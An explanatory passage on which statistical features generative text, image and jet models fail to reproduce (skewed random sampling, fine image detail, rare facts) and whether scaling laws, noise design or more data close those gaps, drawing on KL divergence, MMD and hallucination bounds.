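# Which statistical features generative models fail to reproduce, and whether scale fixes them

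## What a statistical gap is and what scale means

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of material. Examples include the language model behind a chatbot and systems that turn written descriptions into pictures. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles the collection, and a single generated paragraph or photograph now often passes for a real one. Comparing many generated items with many real ones still reveals differences, such as words that turn up too often or fine image texture that is slightly off. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more material, so it matters which differences this reduces and which have some other cause.

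The data distribution gives how likely each possible text, image or recording of a given kind is to occur in real material. The model distribution gives how likely a generative model is to produce each possible output. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) treats a model only as its distribution over possible documents and compares it with the "ground truth". A distributional gap is a measurable difference between a statistic of real material and the same statistic of generated material. Nobody can write down the data distribution, and researchers only have samples from it.

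### A loaded die

A die's true frequencies are known, and both distributions fit in a small table. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) prompted a language model 200 times to roll a die and answer with one integer from 1 to 6, and recorded the probability the model gave each face.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
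| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Model | 0.00006 | 0.406 | 0.450 | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.000001 |

Each of these faces is a valid roll, so a single answer of 3 is not an error, but the frequencies are wrong. The 2 and the 3 together have 86% of the probability, and the 1 and the 6 almost never come up. With a fair die, the chance of rolling neither a 1 nor a 6 in twenty rolls is about three in ten thousand.

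The same kind of gap appears in text. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) had six language models each write 1,000 short descriptions of a person in a coat, with the coats spread evenly over seven colors. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. The instructions also set the standard deviation of the people's heights at 10 cm, but the models' standard deviations ranged from about 1 to 6 cm. No single description of a 172 cm person in a green coat is wrong, so these errors show up only across the whole set.

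These tests are easy to score because the correct frequencies are known in advance, but they don't measure how closely a model matches its training data. A model could copy that data faithfully and still fail. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that models asked for a uniformly random number favor 7 and 42, and suspect that those numbers are common in the training text. If so, the models' answers are far from the uniform distribution the prompt asked for but may be close to the distribution in the training data.

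### How the generators work

Most text generators are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling routine draws one, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step probabilities, p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The same scheme can generate images pixel by pixel or as a grid of image tokens, though Shirvani (2026) notes in *Image Generation Models* that it gets slow at high resolution.

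Diffusion models generate an item over many passes, working on the whole item in each one. Developers add random noise of various strengths to real images and train a network to remove it. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this process as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail.

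In many image and audio systems, an encoder network compresses each training item into a much smaller code, the diffusion or autoregressive model learns to generate codes, and a decoder network turns each code into pixels or a waveform. The decoder increases the resolution in steps called upsampling, and it has to fill in any fine detail missing from the code. Shirvani traces the blurriness of early systems of this type to decoders that minimized squared pixel error, which pushes the output toward the average of all the plausible pixels. A flaw in the decoder affects every image it produces, however large the model that generated the code.

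### Four ways to measure a gap

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average extra cost, in nats, of encoding real data with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) With p for the data distribution and q for the model distribution,

KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

summed over all possible outputs x. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the die above it comes to about 3.4 nats. The 6 alone supplies 2.0 of them and the 1 another 1.3, because a fair die shows those faces a third of the time and the model gives them almost no probability. The researchers' own figure for the same die was 0.71. They averaged over the model's rolls rather than the fair die's, and a face that the model never rolls adds next to nothing to that average. KL divergence in the first sense is what the training of a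 language model reduces: the training loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that no model can remove. The removable part, the reducible loss, is therefore an estimate of it.

A model with a low KL divergence can still produce unconvincing samples. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a hypothetical model that produces white noise 99 times out of 100 and otherwise draws from an excellent image model. The log-probability it gives to a real image is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than the excellent model's, while competing models of 32-by-32-pixel images could differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training photographs produces perfect pictures but gives new real photographs almost no probability.

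KL divergence is also hard to measure. A real document with near-zero probability under the model can increase the divergence by an arbitrarily large amount, but if such documents are rare, the test set probably contains none. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no procedure using a finite set of real samples can be guaranteed to rank two models correctly by KL divergence, even approximately. Finite samples are enough for at least a rough ranking when the measure is based on tests with bounded scores, such as "does this text contain the word *however*?".

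A two-sample test checks whether a single distribution could have produced two collections of samples, without needing the probability of any sample. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to compute a distance between the collections and compare it with a threshold that depends on the sample sizes.

A common choice for that distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average features of two samples. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are, determines the features. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that with a kernel that scores identical items 1 and all other pairs 0, the squared MMD reduces to Σ (q(x) − p(x))². For the die that is 0.21, and the individual differences show that the 3 comes up too often by 0.28 and the 6 too rarely by 0.17. Two paragraphs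 are almost never identical, so researchers compare texts using kernels based on measured properties, such as the rate of past-tense verbs.

MMD and KL divergence penalize different failures. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data that formed several clusters. Minimizing KL divergence stretched the curve over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while minimizing MMD fitted it closely to one cluster and left out the rest. A model that misses part of the data can therefore score better on one measure than on the other. FID for images and MAUVE for text are widely used scores that also compare two collections through their features.

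AUROC, the fourth measure, is the chance that a detector scores a random generated item above a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose each item is one roll, and a detector gives higher scores to the faces that the model overproduces. Its AUROC against the model in the table is about 0.80, the best any detector can do on one roll. With twenty rolls per item, it would be close to 1, because each item gives more evidence of the same gap. An AUROC of 0.5 may mean that there is no gap, or only that the detector is poor.

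### The difference between real and real

Two samples of real material also differ from each other, so a distance above zero is not enough to show a gap. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 to 1. By this measure, the model's die is 0.52 from a fair one. A fair die will itself typically be about 0.06 from the ideal frequencies after 200 rolls and about 0.20 after 20. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the distance that a perfect sampler would show after the same number of draws, and report only the excess.

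No perfect sampler exists for text, so the baseline has to come from real human writing and speech. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared texts from seven instruction-tuned models with human texts in five registers, or varieties of language tied to a situation: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. A program counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text. For the baseline, the researchers repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of texts from the same human corpus and computed the squared MMD between them. This distance fell sharply as the sets grew from 50 to 400 texts, then leveled off. With 600 texts per set, the size they chose, it stayed below about 0.0025 in 95% of draws in every register. Every model's distance from the human texts exceeded that limit in every register, and the gap was largest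 in conversation.

Both halves of this baseline come from one corpus, so it measures little besides sampling error. Two newspapers might differ by more than 0.0025. The result shows that the models do not match BBC news or the other four corpora, but not that they write unlike any human.

Small samples can also hide a gap. Zhao and colleagues split the expected error after N independent draws into a mismatch that stays fixed and a noise term that shrinks like 1/√N. With 1,000 separate requests per distribution, ten of the eleven models they tested failed the statistical test on all fifteen distributions, including the uniform one. They attribute an earlier study's more favorable result partly to its samples of only 100 draws.

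### Three things called scale

Strictly, scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training data, or the training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to adjust the parameters). A scaling experiment changes one or more of these and keeps the rest of the model and training setup fixed. Only such an experiment can support a claim like "this gap halves when the parameters grow tenfold".

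People also speak of scale when they compare a model with its successor, but a new generation usually changes how the model is trained too, and may not use more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the instruction tuning and preference training applied to a base model (a language model trained only to predict text). So if GPT-5's prose is closer to human prose than GPT-4.5's, or further from it, more compute is unlikely to be the reason.

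Post-training can change a gap substantially without changing the parameter count. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate stage, on five simple target distributions. The average total variation distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Prompting can also change a gap. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose almost uniformly on one random-choice task when the prompt was in English and collapsed completely when it was in Chinese.

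Mixing up these meanings makes some evidence look stronger than it is. Gu and colleagues conclude that larger models do not fix the sampling failure, since Qwen3-32B fails the same tests as Qwen3-8B. But both models are post-trained, and post-training can itself distort sampling. When the same researchers looked directly at the probabilities for a random digit, the post-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 put 69% on the digit 3, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. The Qwen3 result therefore leaves open whether larger base models come closer to the data. Comparisons between model families have a similar weakness, because the families differ in training data and tuning as well as in size. In the register study by Nieth and colleagues, for example, Qwen models of 8 and 32 billion parameters came closest to human conversation, fiction and news, ahead of two models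 with 70 billion.

### Four families of gap

In images and sound, many measured gaps concern fine spectral detail and noise. The power spectrum describes how the energy of an image or sound is divided among frequencies, from broad shapes or low tones up to the finest texture. Generated material can get the broad shapes right and the fine detail wrong. Real recordings also contain noise from the camera sensor or microphone, which a generator either imitates or leaves out.

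Rare events are a separate problem. These are unusual words, obscure facts or odd objects that appear only once or a few times in the training data. A model may produce them too seldom or get them wrong, and either failure is hard to detect in a modest sample of its output.

Gaps in word choice and grammar occur in ordinary sentences and are visible only in frequencies measured across many of them. For example, all seven models in the register study tended to use longer words than people do in all five registers.

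Consistency over long spans means that distant parts of one item agree. For example, a character in a novel keeps the same eye color, and a room in a video looks the same after the camera turns away and back. Each page or frame can be faultless even when distant ones contradict each other, so a measure computed only on short pieces will miss the gap.

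## What scaling laws predict about the remaining gap

Each of these kinds of gap needs its own measurements, but the loss that developers track during training covers all of them together. They know a good deal about how it falls as models grow. Under one strong assumption, the loss curve gives an estimate of how far a model still is from the data distribution and how much larger it would have to be to halve that distance.

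### Splitting the loss

The loss of an autoregressive model is the average of −ln q(x) over real items x, where q(x) is the probability that the model gives the item. Write p(x) for the item's true probability. Because −ln q(x) equals −ln p(x) + ln [p(x) / q(x)], the average splits into two parts:

loss = S + KL.

The first part, S = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the items are even to someone who knows their exact probabilities. The second is the KL divergence. A fair die has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats per roll, so a model with exactly the right odds would have a loss of 1.79. The language model that almost never rolled a 1 or a 6 would have a loss of about 5.14, of which 3.35 is KL divergence.

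The subtraction is easy for a die because everyone knows the odds. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs or of English, so researchers infer it from where the loss seems to be heading. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, first set out this way of reading the curve. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and fitted the loss with

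L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α.

Here x is the number of parameters or the training compute, and x₀ and α are fitted constants. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as x grows without limit. The floor is interpreted as the entropy of the data, and the second term, the reducible loss, as the KL divergence between the data and model distributions. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying x by 2^(1/α).

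This reading assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state openly, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the data distribution exactly. If transformers instead miss some pattern at every size, the resulting error never shrinks, so it becomes part of L∞ and is counted as entropy. The estimated gap is then too small, and this can't be detected from the curve. Henighan and colleagues support their reading by noting that the power law held even where the reducible loss was tiny, but this is weak evidence because a permanent error would not change the shape of the curve.

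### Nats per image

Henighan and colleagues shrank about 100 million web photographs to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and trained models to predict them one color value at a time. Each pixel has three color values, so an 8×8 image is 192 tokens long and a 32×32 image is 3,072. At 8×8, their fit of loss against parameter count has x₀ = 80 and α = 0.24. For a model with a billion parameters, the fit gives a reducible loss of (80 / 10⁹)^0.24, or 0.0198 nats per token, which is 3.8 nats per image. The same calculation works for the other two sizes.

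| Image size | Tokens | Fitted floor, nats per token | α | Gap per image at 10⁹ parameters | Parameters needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 192 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 3.8 nats | 18 times as many |
| 16×16 | 768 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 28 nats | 23 times as many |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 356 nats | 207 times as many |

At 8×8 resolution, the gap is about 0.6% of the total loss, and Henighan and colleagues call billion-parameter models nearly perfect at that size. At 32×32, the gap is about 5%. Reducing it to 3.8 nats would take around 10²⁴ parameters if the fit held that far, so adding parameters alone will not achieve this.

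These figures are extrapolations, and the fits are too coarse to justify their precision. The exponent for 32×32 images, rounded to 0.13, could be anything from 0.125 to 0.135, so halving the gap could take 170 to 256 times the parameters. Uncertainty in the floor matters even more. A separate fit against training compute puts the 8×8 floor at 3.13 instead of 3.12, a difference of about 2 nats over 192 tokens, or half the estimated gap. Henighan and colleagues also warn that their largest models had not fully converged. The 8×8 result supports an estimate of "a few nats", but not a figure as precise as 3.8.

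In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the pixel experiments with 105 training runs at 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64. They also found predictable power laws, but they argue that Henighan and colleagues overestimated the benefit of parameters compared with data by using intermediate losses from long training runs in place of shorter runs. For 32×32 images, Henighan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.65, while Yan and colleagues estimated 0.55. The criticism mainly concerns how to divide a compute budget, so it weakens the parameter fits in the table less.

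Henighan and colleagues also fitted scaling laws for models of 64×64 images that an encoder had turned into 256 or 1,024 codes each. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the codes, so it could reach its minimum while every decoded image still had the decoder's flaws.

### The unknown entropy of text

The loss floor for text is unknown. Henighan and colleagues fitted a pure power law, with no floor, to results from earlier language models, including GPT-3, and concluded that even the largest of those models did not allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

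Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) revisits the question with four language models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, measuring their average loss in predicting the next character of real text as the preceding text grew longer. On web pages, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. On poetry, it was higher and seemed to level off. The entropy of English therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much context is counted.

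A model's cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the entropy of text, since it includes the model's KL divergence from the true distribution. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolated the cross-entropy of different models on the same web text to unlimited context and got limits ranging from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character.

The newest scaling-law fits for text estimate the loss floor separately from the loss curve. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) scored 77 public models on web text from August 2026, recent enough that little of it could have been in the training data. They set the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, about 0.46 bits per character, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The fitted exponents range from 0.19 to 0.31 depending on the model family, so halving the reducible loss takes 9 to 38 times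 the parameters, far fewer than for 32×32 images. But the paper describes the uncertain floor as its most important limitation, and the range is wide in absolute terms, since its two ends differ by 74 nats over a passage of 1,000 characters.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured a part of the gap that does not depend on the floor. Two separately trained models of the same size make somewhat different predictions, and pooling the predictions lowers the loss. The loss that pooling removes must have been reducible, so it is a lower limit on the models' average KL divergence. This part shrinks slowly, with exponents of 0.12 to 0.20 in the public model families, so halving it takes from 32 to about 360 times the parameters. If the power laws for this part and for the whole gap both continued forever, the part would eventually exceed the whole, so at least one of them has to bend at some size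 that nobody has yet reached.

Even with clean data, the estimated floor depends on the formula used to fit the losses. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens. A standard formula with a constant floor fitted the results with a mean error of 1.03% and gave a floor of 0.219 nats per token. A more flexible formula had a mean error of 0.82%, gave a floor of zero, and predicted the larger models better. One of the larger test models, with 2.27 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.254, so its remaining gap is 0.035 nats per token under the first formula and 0.254 under the second. But the floor can't actually be zero, because then every variable name in every program would be perfectly predictable.

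Some studies of images fit the loss without a floor, meaning a term for the loss that no model can remove. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025), for example, fits the test loss of its compression models with a single power law. This is enough to forecast the next model's loss, but it doesn't show how much of the loss a better model could remove.

### Deriving the exponent from language

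The exponents above come from fitting curves to trained models. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates one from properties of the text. Its theory covers the case where only the amount of training data limits the model.

The correlation between two tokens in a text weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. A training set of P tokens also contains chance correlations of size about 1/√P. A model can learn a real correlation only if it is larger than the chance ones, so P tokens are enough to learn dependencies up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues call this distance the prediction time horizon.

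The next step is what a longer horizon is worth. The uncertainty about the next token falls as the model takes more context into account, and it approaches its final value as n^−γ. Putting the horizon in place of n gives

loss − floor ∝ P^(−γ/2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. When transformers were trained from scratch on increasing amounts of each text, the loss fell at rates consistent with both predictions. At those rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

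If this is right, long-range structure would be the slow part of the gap. The model learns nearby dependencies quickly, so the loss that remains after training on a given amount of text comes mainly from dependencies too distant to learn from that much data. However, γ cannot be measured directly by counting, because long contexts almost never repeat, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained networks. The estimates were nearly the same for several architectures, but the prediction is not entirely independent of neural networks. Their horizon also reached only a few tens of tokens, the length of a few sentences, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism governs commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens.

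### How much a small loss guarantees

If the estimates are right and a model's KL divergence is known, Pinsker's inequality limits how much any individual statistic can differ between real and generated text. With KL in nats, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most √(KL/2). Total variation is the largest possible difference in how often any yes-or-no property occurs, and it also limits the difference in the average of any score between 0 and 1. For example, if the KL divergence between real and generated documents is 0.02 nats, the share of documents containing the word *however* can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to any other yes-or-no property, including ones that nobody has measured.

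The guarantee disappears quickly as KL grows. At 2 nats the limit on total variation reaches 1, its maximum possible value. Even sharper inequalities allow a total variation of 0.99 at 3.8 nats. So even the nearly perfect 8×8 model has essentially no guarantee on any particular statistic, and the 32×32 model, at 356 nats, is far outside the range where these bounds are useful. All 356 nats could come from faint color variation that no viewer would notice, or some could come from a texture error that a simple program would detect, and the loss would be the same in both cases.

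The inequality does give a useful bound for single steps. The 32×32 model's gap averages 0.116 nats per token, so its probabilities for the next color value, given the real pixels so far, are on average within a total variation distance of 0.24 of the true ones. This bound doesn't carry over to a whole generated image, because the model continues from its own earlier choices and small errors can add up over 3,072 steps.

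Particle physics supplies a case where the total really is small. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, trained models of 25,000 to 85 million parameters on 180 million recorded jets, the narrow sprays of particles that come out of collisions. Jets are highly random, so the floor is high, at 7.193 nats per token, but there is little beyond it to learn. By their fit, the largest model is about 0.0016 nats per token above the floor. With 49 particles in an average jet, that makes about 0.08 nats per jet, and Pinsker's inequality then limits every yes-or-no property to a difference of 20 percentage points. (If the floor is at the bottom of its 95% interval, the gap is about 0.4 nats and the limit 46 points.)

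They also compared 50,000 generated jets with 50,000 real ones on five physical quantities, such as mass and number of particles, that the model had not received as inputs. The distance between the two sets fell along with the loss. According to the fit, it exceeded the distance between two sets of real jets by about 0.04 for the smallest model and by under 0.001 for the largest. That last figure is less than the uncertainty in the real-to-real distance, so as far as the test could tell, scale closed the gap on these five quantities. But about 99.5% of the jets are ordinary, so a poor imitation of the rest would barely affect the loss or the distance.

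### Errors that cost little

The loss is also asymmetric because it averages over real items only. Producing junk raises it only by taking probability away from real items. If a tenth of a model's output is junk and the rest matches the real distribution, its KL divergence is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. If a model instead produces no junk but gives a tenth of real items a thousandth of their correct probability, its KL divergence is about 0.60 nats, nearly six times as much.

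Training on this loss therefore favors models that cover all the data, like the bell curve that stretched over several clusters and the empty space between them. Users have the opposite priorities, since one garbled picture in ten is a serious fault, while a missing type of picture is hard to notice. Developers can reduce the number of garbled pictures by changing the sampling procedure or training the model further, but the scaling fits don't describe the effect of either.

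Some statistics barely change as the loss falls. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained twelve image models, of 18 million to 2 billion parameters, that predict codes from coarse to fine. By their fits, the loss fell by about 60% over that range, but the share of codes guessed wrong fell by only about 5%. The small drop is partly unavoidable, because many codes are unpredictable and even a perfect model would often guess wrong.

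The best use of compute can also depend on whether the goal is low loss or good images. Yan and colleagues had their models complete the lower halves of 32×32 pictures and compared the results with real pictures. The best amount of training data grew as compute to the power 0.45 for loss and 0.51 for completions. At five times the original compute, they predicted that the completions would be at a distance of 244 from the real images, and they measured 240. They also projected the 64×64 models nearly 3,000 times further, to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and got a distance of 93. Real images that they had only shrunk to 64×64 scored 49.6.

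The clearest mismatch is in text. If a model matched the data distribution, the average unpredictability of its generated text would equal its loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the two quantities in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that generated text becomes less predictable and worse in quality as it gets longer. In the new measurements, larger models accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones, with fitted exponents close to zero. Similarly, in the paper's simplified theoretical model, the mismatch shrinks very slowly with more data when the data follow a power law with an exponent near 1.

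## Why fine detail and rare events should be learned last

The training loss doesn't show where the remaining gap is, but theory suggests it is in fine detail in images and sound, facts that appear once or never in the training data, and extreme values in numerical data. These three have different causes, and scale affects them differently.

### Why white noise hides fine detail first

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns carry the layout and overall color, and high-frequency patterns carry edges and texture. In photographs, the low-frequency patterns vary far more from one image to the next. Diffusion models usually add white noise during training. This noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures the weaker high-frequency patterns first.

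Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. The noisy image is √a times the original plus √(1 − a) times noise of variance 1, and a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. For a pattern with variance C, the ratio is

SNR = aC / (1 − a).

Suppose a coarse pattern has a variance of 100 and a fine one has a variance of 0.01. The noise becomes as strong as the fine pattern when 1 − a reaches about 0.01, and as strong as the coarse one when 1 − a reaches about 0.99. As noise is added, fine detail therefore vanishes almost at once, while the layout survives nearly to the end. Generation reverses this process, so the layout appears first and the detail is fitted to it last. Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, measured when each frequency took its final form during generation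 and found this order.

Coming last is not in itself an error, but Falck and colleagues argue that the standard method causes errors by passing through the high frequencies in too few steps. At each step, the program draws the slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This is accurate only if the noise removed in that step is small compared with the signal. For example, if a value is always close to −1 or +1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added, the original must still have been close to −1 or +1. The correct distribution therefore has two peaks, which a bell curve cannot fit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs, the KL divergence between the correct distribution and a bell curve at one step was 0.018 for a high frequency and 0.0003 for a low one. These errors are small, but they can add up over many steps.

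To test the explanation, Falck and colleagues gave the noise the same spectrum as the images, so that every frequency had the same signal-to-noise ratio at every step. The divergence for the high frequency fell to 0.00013, about the same as for the low one. They then trained a simple classifier to tell real images from generated ones, using two numbers that summarized the highest frequencies of each image. Its accuracy was 62% to 65% on the standard model's images, depending on how wide a band of frequencies it used, and about 52%, close to guessing, on images from the model trained with the new noise. In another test, the training images were black squares with 46 to 50 white dots. The standard model drew too many dots on average, while the new one drew the right number.

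The new method did no better overall on ordinary image quality. Falck and colleagues tried two noise schedules for each method and scored the results with FID, where lower is better. With 1,000 sampling steps, the better schedule for the new method scored 13.6 on CIFAR-10, against 13.9 for the standard method, and 19.8 against 20.1 on photographs of churches. On faces the standard method did clearly better, scoring 6.6 against 8.6. Falck and colleagues point out that FID may not reflect errors in the highest frequencies.

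The experiment changed the training loss as well as the noise. The new loss divides the error at each frequency by that frequency's variance, which penalizes mistakes in fine detail more than a plain squared error would. This reweighting could explain part of the improvement. Neither change adds parameters, data or compute, so at least some of the gap in fine detail comes from design choices. Davidson and colleagues improved existing models without retraining them, by adding noise during generation mainly at the frequencies the model had not finished generating. On 256×256 images, this lowered the FID of one large model from 8.26 to 6.27.

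### How long fine detail takes to learn

Models can also learn fine detail late in training for a different reason. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) splits the variation among images into directions, meaning patterns of pixels that vary together. In face photographs, the directions with the most variance describe the coarse shape of the face, and those with the least describe fine texture.

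They solved the training equations exactly for a linear denoiser, a network that can only form weighted sums of pixel values. For a direction with variance λ and noise with variance σ², such a network has to learn one number, the fraction λ / (λ + σ²) of the noisy signal to keep. Training approaches that number at a speed proportional to λ + σ². A direction takes shape mainly at noise levels close to its own variance, where the speed is about 2λ, so the time it needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ. Wang and Pehlevan write this as

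training time ∝ λ^−α, with α close to 1.

By this law, a direction with a tenth of another's variance takes ten times as long to learn. If training stops early, the model has not finished learning the fine details. Researchers have suggested that this may explain malformed letters and finger joints in generated pictures.

The law held well in the simplest test, where fully connected networks trained on artificial Gaussian data gave exponents of 1.05 to 1.13. On 32×32 photographs of faces, the exponent was 0.48 for directions whose variance had to grow during training and 0.35 for those whose variance had to shrink, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes only two or three times as long to learn.

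The effect almost disappeared in convolutional U-Nets, which many image generators use. These networks apply the same small filter all over the image, which ties many frequencies together. All the growing directions rose at the same time, so the exponent was about zero. Network width seems to explain this, because convolutional networks with only 4 channels learned the directions in order, while those with 128 channels learned them almost together. Wang and Pehlevan think the order could return in newer systems that generate codes with dozens or hundreds of channels, but they did not test any.

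Where the law applies, more training compute closes the gap, and the amount needed is predictable. The law probably doesn't explain the flaw that Falck and colleagues found, because their networks were also convolutional U-Nets and they removed the flaw without longer training.

### Estimating what the data left out

Every training photograph contains some fine detail, but a particular fact may appear in none of the training documents. The documents can still be used to estimate how common such missing facts are.

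Suppose a collection contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about a village doctor and a bus driver. We can estimate how often the next statement will be about somebody new by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for every statement about Einstein or Curie, but not for the doctor or the driver, so the estimate is two in ten, or 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which says that the total probability of everything not yet seen is about equal to the share of samples that are singletons, items that appear exactly once. The estimate is very rough with ten samples, but its error shrinks about as fast as 1/√n as the number of samples n grows.

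Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connect this estimate to the false statements that language models produce. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what somebody ate for lunch, which no rule can predict. They also assume that the model is calibrated, roughly meaning that the share of its output it gives to a group of statements matches how often such statements occur in real text. A calibrated model trained on the collection above should make about 20% of its birthday statements about people missing from the collection. It has no information about their birthdays, so it will get 364 out of 365 wrong. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under a regularity assumption and with at least 99% probability,

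false-statement rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The bound holds even if the training data contain no errors, so a model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones. Its distribution therefore differs greatly from the data distribution in how often false statements occur.

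Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and E the number of wrong answers available for each question. Then, again with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than the singleton rate plus 13/√N. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, every perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time, and at least one errs no more than about 20.0% of the time. The singleton rate is therefore almost the exact answer in this idealized setting. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing N is about 0.90, and the bound gives no information.

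Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training loss, so ordinary training tends to remove the mismatch. A post-trained model can avoid the bound by declining to answer, which makes it poorly calibrated in this sense.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data whose singleton rate they controlled. They first trained models that predict each entry of a record from the previous entry alone, using 10,000 records about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope is about half the one that perfect calibration would give, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also increased with the singleton rate.

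They then fine-tuned the older language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. Again, a lower singleton rate came with fewer false statements. Deliberately miscalibrating the model also helped, as the bound suggests it can. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training reduced false statements by about 40% in the smallest T5 model. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%.

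These experiments support the direction of the effect but not the exact formula. Miao and Kearns say the formula's coefficients varied too much between models to determine. Every training set also had 10,000 entries, so a set with few singletons contained fewer different biographies to learn. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing each fact more often rather than from having fewer facts missing.

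### What more data and more parameters change

More data changes which facts are singletons. In a collection ten times as large, the village doctor probably appears several times, but people who were missing before now appear once. Kalai and Vempala note that when frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of the distinct items can remain singletons however large the collection grows.

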